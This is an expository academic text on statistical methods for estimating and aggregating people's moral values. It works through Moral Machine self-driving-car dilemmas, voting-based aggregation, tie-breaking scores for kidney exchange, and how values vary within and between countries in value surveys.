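In a model that adds up weighted features, putting the same person on both sides of a dilemma changes nothing, because their value cancels out. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians to look for cases where this kind of addition fails. Their starting model gave each character a fixed value and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6 percent of the held-out answers. A neural network, which could combine the same information in any way, predicted 76.8 percent. No model could have exceeded about 80 percent, because people who saw the same dilemma disagreed.

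So the additive model was only slightly less accurate on average. To find out where it went wrong, the researchers compared its predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers. They call this method scientific regret minimization, and they use it to avoid trying to explain flukes in the data. The largest gap between the additive model and the raw answers was in a dilemma where 99 percent of 649 respondents had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent did so, which suggests that the 99 percent figure was probably an error in the data. The network, which had learned from millions of other answers, did not reproduce it.

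The largest gaps between the additive model and the network were more informative. Many came from dilemmas in which the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. In one, the additive model predicted that 70 percent of respondents would let the person die, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal, but only 30 percent did. The researchers added a rule that people come before animals, then other rules and combinations of rules, until the model was as accurate as the network.

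Some of the combinations were about blame. Suppose a respondent chooses between a girl and an old woman, then faces the same choice with an adult woman added to each side. The added women should cancel out, and they roughly did when the girl's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, respondents penalised that side more if an adult was with the girl. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks a traffic rule but not an adult. They tested this in a new experiment with predictions registered in advance. They found three of the four differences they predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted none.

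In another experiment, participants choosing between a dog and a human saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other people. The additive model can give criminals a low value, but to explain the Moral Machine answers, the researchers also had to exempt criminals from the rule that people come before animals.

If the importance of being young depends on who else is crossing and whether they are breaking the law, a single weight for "young" is an average over situations. Its size will depend partly on which dilemmas the respondents saw, as the average effects in the original Moral Machine study did.

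Some of these patterns could also arise because Agrawal and colleagues fitted one set of values to everybody's answers. Mixing people with different values can make their combined choices look more complicated than any individual's. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines two cases in which choices seem to violate the rule that the chance of picking an option depends only on its position on a scale of value. In both, differences between people were enough to explain the violations well. A hierarchical version of the additive model might therefore do better than one with a single set of values for everyone.

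### Weak values or careless answers

Kim and colleagues fix the amount of randomness, so a visitor who clicks at random will get weights near zero and will look in the model like someone who hardly cares about age, number of lives or species.

Careless visitors also distort the estimates for the group. Suppose four fifths of respondents answer seriously, and their weights on two features are uncorrelated, each with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25. The other fifth click at random, so their weights look like zero. Across all respondents, the mean for each feature falls to 0.8, the variance rises to 0.36, and the two weights have a correlation of 0.44. If visitors from one country were more careless than those from another, the two countries could also seem to differ in how much their people disagree and which of their values go together.

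How long people take to answer is a further clue to how strong their preferences are. Kim and colleagues examined 22,451 decisions by 1,727 American respondents, leaving out any that took more than two minutes because visitors could step away and come back. They estimated each respondent's weights and used them to predict the chance that the respondent would swerve in each dilemma. People took longer to decide when that chance was closer to one half.

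The researchers see this as evidence that the model captures how people resolve dilemmas. It offers some support, because they did not use the response times to fit the weights. But any model that predicted the choices about as well would probably show the same pattern. The close dilemmas may also have taken longer to read, for instance if they involved more characters.

Kim and colleagues suggested going further and using response times to estimate the weights, with the help of a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers evidence for the two options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up, though it also fluctuates at random. If v is the strength of the preference and b is the threshold, the chance of choosing the preferred option is

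P = 1/(1 + e^(-2bv))

Someone with a strong preference and a low threshold (v = 1, b = 0.5) chooses their preferred option with probability 0.73. So does someone with half the preference and twice the threshold (v = 0.5, b = 1). Their choices look the same, but the second person takes four times as long to choose on average, so their response times show which has the stronger preference.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. Choices alone cannot do this when people's preferences differ. The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, and careless respondents are likely to break that assumption by deciding too quickly. The model also fixes the size of the random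 fluctuations, so a person whose thinking fluctuates more than other people's will still look like someone with weaker preferences and a lower threshold. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, so we don't yet know how well it works for moral dilemmas.

### Asking people to correct their estimated values

Another way to improve an estimate of someone's values is to show it to them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did this with 450 people. Each person judged 20 everyday moral dilemmas by choosing which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. A language model had first identified ten considerations that might matter in such dilemmas, including privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition.

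A third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the rest also saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal, such as that they cared about privacy. Some of them could accept or remove each statement, and others could change its strength on a five-point scale.

The researchers then estimated each person's weights from their choices and corrections together. Accepting or removing statements raised prediction accuracy on held-back choices by 4.5 percentage points over using the same person's choices alone. Changing the strengths raised it by 2.3 points. The corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to fit, and their advantage faded as choices accumulated.

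The calculation resembles partial pooling, except that it pulls the estimate toward what the person has said about themselves instead of toward the group mean. This could help the dissenter with a weight of −0.2, who would otherwise have to answer well over a hundred dilemmas to escape the group's influence. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues did not compare their method with a model that pools across people, so their experiment doesn't show whether a person's own statements are a better guide than other members' answers.

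People may also approve of a description that does not predict their choices. In a parallel experiment about films, 151 participants accepted or removed statements about their tastes. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries to summaries based on their choices alone, but the corrections did not improve predictions.

People's statements and choices can disagree even when both reflect the same stable values. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) studied experiments in which people chose between a safer and a riskier gamble and also stated amounts of money or odds that would make two gambles equally attractive. In 70 to 80 percent of the experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when stating these amounts or odds. But random error and differences between people can produce such a gap even if everyone's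 preferences are stable, and 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences.

However, when the researchers used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, and assumed that both preferences and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 data sets. They acknowledge that a rejection might mean that people's preferences change with the method of asking, or only that the assumptions about noise and individual differences are false.

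## Averaging individual models to decide for self-driving cars and kidney exchange

Kim and colleagues estimated people's values but did not address how to combine them into a decision. The system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses early Moral Machine data to estimate moral weights for each visitor. It then averages the weights across visitors and uses the averages to choose what a self-driving car should do.

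Noothigattu and colleagues argue that engineers have no accepted ethical principles to build into a car, because philosophers have debated them for centuries without agreeing. They propose automating moral choices with an aggregate of people's opinions instead, but only when the car has no technical way to avoid a dilemma and the law does not settle what to do. If people later agree on a principle, engineers could add it, and the aggregate would decide only the cases that the principle leaves open.

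This still requires a moral position on whose opinions count, which features matter and how to combine the answers. The researchers ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they note that the dilemmas leave out how likely or serious each injury is.

### From 18 million comparisons to one set of weights

The system collects comparisons, learns a model of each voter, summarises those models as a single model, and chooses between options when a dilemma arises. The data consisted of 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, about 14 per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues described every outcome by 23 features, including the number of each type of character, the total number of characters, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

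For the learning step they used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a random-utility model in which the value that voter i gives to option x varies around an average:

U_i(x) ~ Normal(β_i·x, 1/2)

Here β_i is the list of the voter's weights, and β_i·x is the weighted sum of the features of x. The 1/2 is the variance. The random parts of two options are independent, so their difference has a variance of 1, and the chance that the voter chooses x over y is

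P = Φ(β_i·x − β_i·y)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A difference of 1 gives a chance of 0.84, compared with 0.73 under the logistic formula. The researchers gave each voter the weights that made that voter's own answers most probable.

To summarise N voters, they took the mean of the weights:

β̄ = (β_1 + β_2 + … + β_N)/N

In a dilemma, the car chooses the option with the highest β̄·x. It can do this in a split second, whereas evaluating 1.3 million separate models would take too long.

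Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred a summary that reproduced the full mix of the voters' rankings, but they saw no straightforward way to compute one. They used the voters' average utility instead and proved that the mean weights match it as closely as a single Thurstone-Mosteller model can. But averaging utilities removes almost all information about disagreement. If half the voters give an option a value of 10 and half give it −10, the average is 0, the same as if every voter were indifferent. The summary does include some randomness, but only as much as one wavering person's choices would have.

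### Why the voting rules agree

Different voting rules often pick different winners, so the designers of a system that relies on voting have to justify their choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice hardly matters in their system. The proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

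The theorem covers every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which vote, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up in some voters' rankings can't make it lose. Both the Borda count and plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, meet all three conditions.

Suppose that a swap-dominates b, but a rule of this kind elects b and not a. Wherever a ranking with a above b is more common than the same ranking with a and b swapped, we can swap them in the surplus votes. These changes only move b up and a down, so by monotonicity b must still win and a must still lose. But the votes are now the original votes with the names a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must elect a. This is a contradiction, so any such rule that elects b must also elect a.

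In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, an option with a higher mean utility swap-dominates one with a lower mean utility, because the random parts of their utilities are independent and have the same variance. Every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule therefore selects the option with the highest mean utility, either alone or in a tie for first place.

The theorem applies to the rankings generated by a single set of weights, and the voters themselves may have no option that swap-dominates the others. Imagine a car with three possible manoeuvres. A saves five passengers, B saves three passengers and three pedestrians, and C saves five pedestrians. The voters form three camps:

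| Voters | Weight per passenger | Weight per pedestrian | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 2 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| 35% | 2 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Mean weights | 4.1 | 3.9 | 20.5 | 24 | 19.5 |

Plurality elects A, which 40 percent of the voters put first. The Borda count elects B, because 60 percent prefer B to A and 65 percent prefer B to C. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other, because swapping them makes some rankings less common and others more common. The ranking A, B, C has 40 percent of the voters and B, A, C has 12.5 percent, but C, A, B has none and C, B, A has 35 percent.

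Once the mean weights replace the voters, both rules elect B. In the summary model, B comes first in more than 99.9 percent of rankings, although three quarters of the voters put something else first. So the agreement between voting rules comes from the averaging. B may well be a good compromise, but the theorem doesn't show that these voters would accept it under whatever rule they were used to. Summarising the voters as a mixture of several models would preserve camps like these, but Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's framework would not then apply.

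A single set of weights does make the car's decisions more consistent. If C became impossible, a plurality vote among the real voters would switch from A to B, because the voters who favoured C prefer B to A. The researchers proved that, with their summary model, removing a losing option never changes the winner under the Borda count.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew, with ten features and five options per dilemma. When the system learned from 30 comparisons per voter, the learned weights gave the same Borda winner as the true weights in 84.3 percent of dilemmas. With 100 comparisons, this rose to 92.4 percent. At 30 comparisons, doubling the number of voters raised agreement to 89.3 percent because some errors cancelled out, while doubling the number of features lowered it to 74.6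 percent.

The Moral Machine system had 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter, so its individual models are probably poor. The researchers recognise this and mention Kim and colleagues' partial pooling as a remedy. They also describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted on where donations should go. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

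To test the summarising step, the researchers compared the mean weights with a Borda count over all the individual models. The results matched in up to 93.9 percent of the simulated dilemmas. However, the researchers drew the simulated voters' weights from a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. When there are two options, the mean and the majority of such a population always favour the same one, so the simulation left out the divided groups for which averaging is most questionable.

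On the Moral Machine data, the summary agreed with the Borda count in 98.2 percent of 3,000 dilemmas when there were two options, and in 95.1 percent when there were ten. With two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so this result suggests that the mean of these learned models seldom opposed the majority, although it can, as in the earlier example of sparing pedestrians. The percentages do not measure how often the car would do what the voters wanted, because the Borda count used the models' predictions. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas.

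### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied averaging in a population with a majority and a minority whose weights differ. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the dilemmas on which the two groups disagree than its share of the population. This shortfall grows as the groups' values move further apart.

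With only two features, each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the average is an arrow between them that lies closer to the majority's. If the two groups' arrows are equally long and the dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the minority's share of wins in dilemmas on which the groups disagree equals the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. A minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of these dilemmas when the groups' arrows are at a right angle, and about 13 percent when they are 150 degrees apart.

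Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate, because more extreme weights move the mean further. An outcome is stable if no voter would gain by changing their answers. Feffer and colleagues found that there may be no stable outcome when voters answer strategically, and that whenever one exists in their model, the majority wins every dispute.

One alternative is to keep the models separate and have them vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tried this with Moral Machine data, using voting rules designed to give minorities a fair share of decisions over time. Thirteen answers per respondent were too few to model each person accurately, so it used one model per country as a voter. A single model fitted to all the data performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it favoured majority and plurality opinions. The proportional rules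 could protect a minority of countries, but not a minority within a country, because each country's model had already combined its respondents' answers.

If every voter's weights give one option a higher value than another, the mean weights do too. Averaging therefore satisfies the weak Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer an option that everyone prefers. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that this protection can fail when researchers ignore the context in which people judged simulated dilemmas, and that a broad class of aggregation methods then violates the principle. The paper treats this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data.

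### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave a group's weights a much smaller role. A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor who is not compatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients trade donors, and an algorithm looks for the trades that allow the most transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can trade donors with only one of the other two, so one type B patient has to wait.

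Freedman and colleagues asked 100 online workers which characteristics a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. The workers most often named age (80 for and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example), health-related behaviour (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). The researchers reduced each characteristic to two values, which gave eight types of patient. Another 289 workers then each judged all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices.

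To estimate a score p for each type, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing type i over type j is

P = p_i/(p_i + p_j)

This is the logistic formula in another form, with p equal to e raised to the power of the option's value. They set the highest score to 1:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score | Chance of losing to the top type |
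|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1 | – |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.81 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 | 0.91 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 | 0.93 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.97 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.98 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.997 |

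This study in effect takes a vote, although Noothigattu and colleagues remark that it does not. Every worker judged every pair, so the scores rank the types in the same order as their Borda counts. The study uses one set of scores for all 289 workers, even though 28 answers from each would have shown a good deal about how they differed.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants without using these scores. Among the sets of trades that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. No worker had compared one patient with two, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to let the scores reduce the number of transplants. If the scores were used that way, one patient of the top type would outweigh seven patients, one of each other type, whose scores total only 0.48.

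### Why a 0.9 preference is not nine times the value

In the table, the young, healthy patient who rarely drank has a 0.91 chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical patient who drank frequently. The ratio of their scores is almost ten, but this does not mean that saving the first patient is worth ten times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues make the same point about a young patient whom people prefer to an old one with probability 0.9, and they consider the kidney study's main weakness to be that it uses such scores to measure social benefit. Freedman and colleagues themselves deny that saving a patient of the top type is more than four times as important as saving one of the second type.

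Choice probabilities show how reliably people prefer one option to another, not how much better they think it is. Suppose two patients are identical except that one would live a month longer. Nearly everybody might choose that patient. If 99 percent did, the ratio of the scores would be 99, even though they might think the extra month matters very little.

Like the size of moral weights, the ratio depends on how consistently people answer. If people had the same values but answered with half the randomness, odds of 9 to 1 would become 81 to 1. Disagreement can also produce odds of 9 to 1, when 90 percent of people always choose the young patient and 10 percent always choose the old one, even if neither group thinks the difference is large. To learn how much more one life counts than another, researchers would need to ask about trade-offs, such as whether to save one patient of one type or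 two of another.

Even when the scores only break ties, their sizes could matter. One patient of the top type and one of the bottom type have a total score of 1.003, while two patients of the second type have a total of 0.472, so the algorithm would choose the first pair. With equally spaced scores in the same order, it could choose the second pair. To test whether this mattered in practice, Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of kidney exchange 20 times with each set of scores. The results were almost the same, so they depended almost entirely on the order of the types.

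The algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients of every type without scores, but when it used scores to break ties, it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. The overall share of patients matched hardly changed. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. Freedman and colleagues offer the method as a proof of concept and advise against using these particular weights in a real exchange, which would need medical advice and the participation of patients, donors and hospital staff.

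### Voters who change their own answers

Both systems treat a single answer as evidence of a lasting preference, but people can answer the same question differently when asked again. Boerstler and colleagues repeated kidney questions in two studies, and analysed the 19 of 30 and 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers. In the larger study, people departed from their usual answers to controversial pairs about one time in seven, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

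Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the most evenly divided pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar values, as a random-utility model predicts.

Models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about 74 percent. Some disagreement is inevitable because a session has only 60 questions, and even models of simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule agreed on only about 88 percent. The disagreement between one person's sessions was therefore larger than the method's error would explain, and only a little smaller than the disagreement between two people.

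Averaging over many people removes much of this instability if it is random. On the most evenly divided pair, 52.9 percent of all answers favoured Patient A. If the same 52 people had each answered only once, chance would have put Patient B ahead in about a quarter of such surveys. With a million people, this would almost never happen.

But a large sample does not help if one group answers less consistently than the other. Suppose 55 percent of voters usually favour A but choose it only 70 percent of the time, while the other 45 percent choose B 95 percent of the time. A will get about 41 percent of the answers, however many people take part. Averaging the weights also favours B, because people who answer more consistently get larger weights. Each B supporter shifts the mean about three times as much as each A supporter. That may be fair if consistency reflects stronger conviction, but it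 could also reflect a more mechanical way of answering.

Not all the changes are random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study of kidney allocation, found that some participants simplified their decisions over time, for instance by considering fewer features. Prediction errors grew over time for people whose answers and decision models were both unstable. Averaging such a person's old and new answers may describe a way of deciding that they no longer use.

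### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

Several rules that Keswani and colleagues heard in interviews do not fit a list of fixed weights. One participant cared whether someone had dependents, but not how many, because losing a parent seemed terrible whether one child suffered it or two. A model with a single weight per dependent cannot represent this rule, because it has to count a second dependent as much as the first.

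Another participant looked at years of life first and turned to dependents only if the years were close. A third valued time on the waiting list but would disregard it if a newcomer had a year to live. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

Past drinking, like hours of work, mattered to people for different reasons. Some blamed the patient for acting irresponsibly, while others saw drinking as a sign that the patient might not look after a new kidney. The two groups would probably agree about someone who still drank, but might disagree about someone who had stopped for good. Freedman and colleagues' profiles described only drinking before diagnosis, so a single score for heavy drinkers combines both concerns.

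More flexible models could represent thresholds and exceptions, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that better predictions would be enough. Their participants cared about how a decision was made, and some revised their views when they had to give reasons, which people don't have to do in a survey of quick choices. When the interviewers described several decision strategies, many participants said that weighing the features best matched their own thinking, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and one of them hoped a computer would spare people the guilt of choosing. But 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

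## National value surveys and the variety inside countries

The kidney study used the same 28 pairs of patients for every worker. National value surveys are less focused. The World Values Survey covers religion, family, work and politics in dozens of countries, and only some of its questions are relevant to any one value. Researchers still use such surveys to score whole countries, for example on how traditional they are. Most of the questions are about what respondents themselves value, which can differ from what they think their compatriots value.

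### From the share who agree to a score

Item-response models connect people's answers to a position on a hidden scale. In an educational test the scale is ability, and questions can be easy or hard to answer. In a value survey it might be attachment to tradition, and statements can be easy or hard to agree with. Each person has a position, θ. Each statement has a threshold, κ, which is the position at which a person is equally likely to agree or disagree, and a noise level, σ, which measures how loosely answers depend on position. The chance that a person agrees is

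P = Φ((θ − κ)/σ)

where Φ is the normal curve that Noothigattu and colleagues used for their voters.

Estimating one person's θ takes many answers from that person. Caughey and Warshaw (2015), in *Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model*, start from the fact that opinion polls have rarely asked enough questions on one subject to do this. They estimate the mean of each group instead. Their model assumes that members' positions follow a normal distribution, the one-peaked shape that Kim and colleagues also chose, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The share of the group that agrees is then

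p = Φ((μ − κ)/√(s² + σ²))

*Supplementary Materials for Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion* (2014) derives this formula. A randomly chosen member agrees if their position plus a random error exceeds the threshold. Position and error are normally distributed and independent, so their variances add.

The table gives the share who agree in three populations, for two statements that each have a noise level of 1.

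| Population | Statement with threshold 0 | Statement with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, all members identical | 69% | 31% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 64% | 36% |
| Mean 0.71, standard deviation 1 | 69% | 42% |

The first two populations have the same mean, but variety among the members moves the share who agree closer to one half. A united population with a mean of 0.5 and a divided one with a mean of 0.71 agree with the first statement at the same rate. The second statement distinguishes them, because agreement falls more slowly in a divided population as the statements get harder.

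The basic model assumes that views vary by the same amount within every group in any given year. Caughey and Warshaw warn that this can mislead, since African Americans in many states, for example, may have more uniform political preferences than other racial groups. They describe an extension that estimates a separate spread for each group. It needs more data, but the spread may be interesting in its own right.

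Their largest example in the supplement measures support for Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, using Gallup polls of 644,370 people from 1936 to 1952. Pollsters rarely asked a respondent more than a couple of political questions, and they asked three quarters of the 453 questions in only one year each. Caughey and Warshaw could still follow opinion over time by grouping respondents by state, race and region. They estimate that the public moved almost half a standard deviation to the right between 1940 and 1942, and that the South went from the region most supportive of the New Deal in 1937 to the most conservative in 1943.

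Even this national figure depended on a choice about whose opinions to count. Caughey and Warshaw gave Black Southerners no weight, because the Southern states prevented almost all of them from voting and pollsters had interviewed very few. The result describes the potential electorate of the time rather than all adults in the country.

A single score also assumes that all the questions measure the same underlying scale. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether the public's attitudes have one dimension, two or three, or hardly any structure. If people's views on taxation and on labour unions vary separately, their average position on "the New Deal" will depend on how many questions the pollsters happened to ask about each.

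### Questions that measure the same thing everywhere

Researchers can compare the scores of two populations only if the questions have measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same position on the scale have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever population they belong to.

Suppose everyone in two countries has a position of 0.5, and a statement has a threshold of 0 in the original language. In the first country, 69 percent agree with the statement. The translation sounds harsher, which raises the threshold in the second country to 0.5, so only 50 percent agree there. A researcher who assumes the same threshold in both countries will conclude that the second has a mean position of 0, although people in both hold the same values.

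If the translators mistranslated one statement out of ten, researchers could detect the error by comparing it with the other nine, because the second country would look unusually low on that statement alone. If people in the second country were more reluctant to agree with any statement, all ten thresholds would rise together. The answers would then look the same as if the country had a lower mean, and surveying more people would not help researchers tell the two explanations apart.

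The same problem arises over time, because a statement that was radical in 1936 may have been ordinary by 1952. Caughey and Warshaw keep each question's threshold constant to make different years comparable, but they admit that this assumption is clearly implausible for some questions. Letting the thresholds vary makes it harder to say what a change in the score means. They note that comparing states within one year needs weaker assumptions than comparing different years.

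The Moral Foundations Questionnaire shows how hard it is to meet this requirement for moral values. It is based on a theory that people everywhere can draw on a small set of moral concerns, which cultures develop to different degrees. The first version had 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rated how relevant various considerations were when they decided what is right or wrong, and how much they agreed with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

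Hundreds of studies had used the questionnaire before Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a 20-question version in 27 countries and found that it lacked the invariance needed to compare those countries. Another study found that Iranians' raw scores could not be compared with Americans' because the two populations responded to the questions in different patterns. In most populations outside the rich Western countries, answers to the care questions or to the fairness questions also correlated only weakly with one another, so each set was probably not measuring a single concern.

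Atari, Haidt and colleagues responded with a second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They divided fairness into equality, the concern that people should be treated alike or get the same, and proportionality, the concern that rewards should match effort or merit. A person can care about both. With a single fairness score, a country whose people mainly want equal shares could get the same average as one whose people mainly want hard work to be rewarded.

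The researchers developed the new questionnaire in three studies. The first had 3,360 participants from five populations, the second had 3,902 from 19, and the third had 1,410 from three. They report that equality and proportionality were distinct, that the questionnaire was reliable and valid across the second study's populations, and that it predicted other measures better than the old version did in the third study. To check comparability, they used alignment, a method that tolerates small differences in how questions work and looks for the scale on which the fewest questions differ much.

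The second study had about 205 people per population, so the standard error of a population's mean is about 0.07 of the standard deviation among its members. That is precise enough to detect moderate differences between means, provided the samples resemble the populations, but how the values are related within any one country is much less certain.

Atari and colleagues found that the connections between moral concerns varied across populations, with different concerns central in each. This counts against using one table of covariances for every culture. A model that learned in one country that people who value loyalty also value authority might predict individuals' values poorly in another, even if it had both countries' means right.

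### How much of the variation lies between countries

Even a perfectly comparable set of national scores leaves open how much nationality has to do with people's values. Researchers can answer this by dividing the total variance in two. The between-country variance measures how far the national means spread around the world mean, and the within-country variance measures how far people spread around their own country's mean. The between-country share is

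between/(between + within)

In 2011 the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz used three large international surveys to compare how much values vary within and between countries. They found much more variation within countries, and more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. They considered conformity the value most likely to reflect a shared national culture.

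Suppose differences between countries account for 10 percent of the total variance in a value, and two countries' means are one standard deviation of national means apart. If the value is normally distributed within each country, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other only about 59 percent of the time. For countries two standard deviations apart, the figure is 68 percent. National means can therefore be reliable for ranking countries but poor for predicting a particular citizen's values.

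Moral foundations research provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In an earlier study with the first questionnaire, people from Eastern cultures cared slightly more about loyalty and purity than people from Western ones. Atari and colleagues observe that differences by gender or political ideology within a culture could be larger. But all the participants had found an academic website and answered in English, so they may have been more like one another than their compatriots are.

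The measured within-country share is also too high if it includes random error. Errors mostly cancel out in a national average based on a thousand people, but they remain in each individual's score. In the example, if half of the within-country variance were error, the between-country share of the real variation would be 0.10/0.55, or 18 percent instead of 10. Response styles can instead make the between-country share look too large. If people in some countries tend to agree with everything, the national means will differ more than the values do.

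### A mean that describes nobody

A large within-country variance can come from a broad range of opinion or from two opposed camps. The table shows three imaginary countries in which people rate how justifiable a practice is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Blank cells mark answers that nobody gives.

| Answer | Country P | Country Q | Country R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 22.5% |
| 2 | 25% | | |
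| 3 | 25% | | |
| 4 | | 10% | |
| 5 | | 40% | 27.5% |
| 6 | | 40% | 27.5% |
| 7 | | 10% | |
| 8 | 25% | | |
| 9 | 25% | | |
| 10 | | | 22.5% |
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Variance | 9.25 | 0.65 | 9.25 |

The mean describes Country Q well, since 80 percent of its people are within half a point of it. In Country P, nobody is within two points of the mean. Reporting that P's people find the practice "moderately justifiable" would attribute to them a view none of them holds.

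Publishing the variance would distinguish P from Q but not from R, where 55 percent of people are close to the mean and the rest are at the two extremes. A compromise near 5.5 would suit most people in R but no one in P, although both camps in P might still prefer it to losing outright.

Means can be just as misleading about change. Suppose that a tenth of P's people reverse their position, moving from 2 or 3 up to 8 or 9, while the rest do not change. The national mean rises by 0.6, which looks like a small shift across the whole country.

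### Countries as mixtures of types

A latent-class model describes a population like Country P by its hidden types and their sizes. Each type has its own probability of giving each answer, and within a type the answers to different questions are independent. The share of country c that agrees with statement q is

p_cq = π_c1·a_1q + π_c2·a_2q + …

where π_c1 is the share of the country's people who belong to type 1, and a_1q is the chance that a person of that type agrees with q.

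Nobody tells the model who belongs to which type. It infers this from the answers that occur together in the same person. Suppose half of a country's people agree with each of two statements. If they were all of one type, with a 0.5 chance of agreeing each time, their answers would combine like two coin tosses. If half belonged to a type that agrees with probability 0.9 and half to a type that agrees with probability 0.1, the combinations would be very different:

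| Answers | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 25% | 41% |
| Agrees with one | 50% | 18% |
| Agrees with neither | 25% | 41% |

Under the two-type model, someone who agrees with both statements almost certainly (99 percent) belongs to the type that agrees more often, while someone who agrees with only one is equally likely to belong to either. Caughey and Warshaw's model could not use this information, because it uses only the number of people in a group who agree with each question, not which answers came from the same person. That suits polls in which each respondent answers one or two questions, but it means the model cannot detect the types.

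The political scientists Lisa Blaydes and Justin Grimmer built a model of this kind for 57 countries in the World Values Survey. It treats each country as a mixture of types of people, and people of the same type have the same answer probabilities in every country. Countries therefore differ in how common each type is, and a person may have more in common with people of the same type abroad than with most of their compatriots.

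The model is designed to measure how varied values are inside countries, which a national mean leaves out. In a country where the two types in the example are equally common, two randomly chosen people belong to the same type half the time. If 80 percent of people belonged to one type, this would happen 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In a third country, everyone might have a 0.5 chance of agreeing with each statement. The share agreeing would be 50 percent on every question, as in the evenly split country, but under the model the third country would have complete consensus because everyone belongs to one type.

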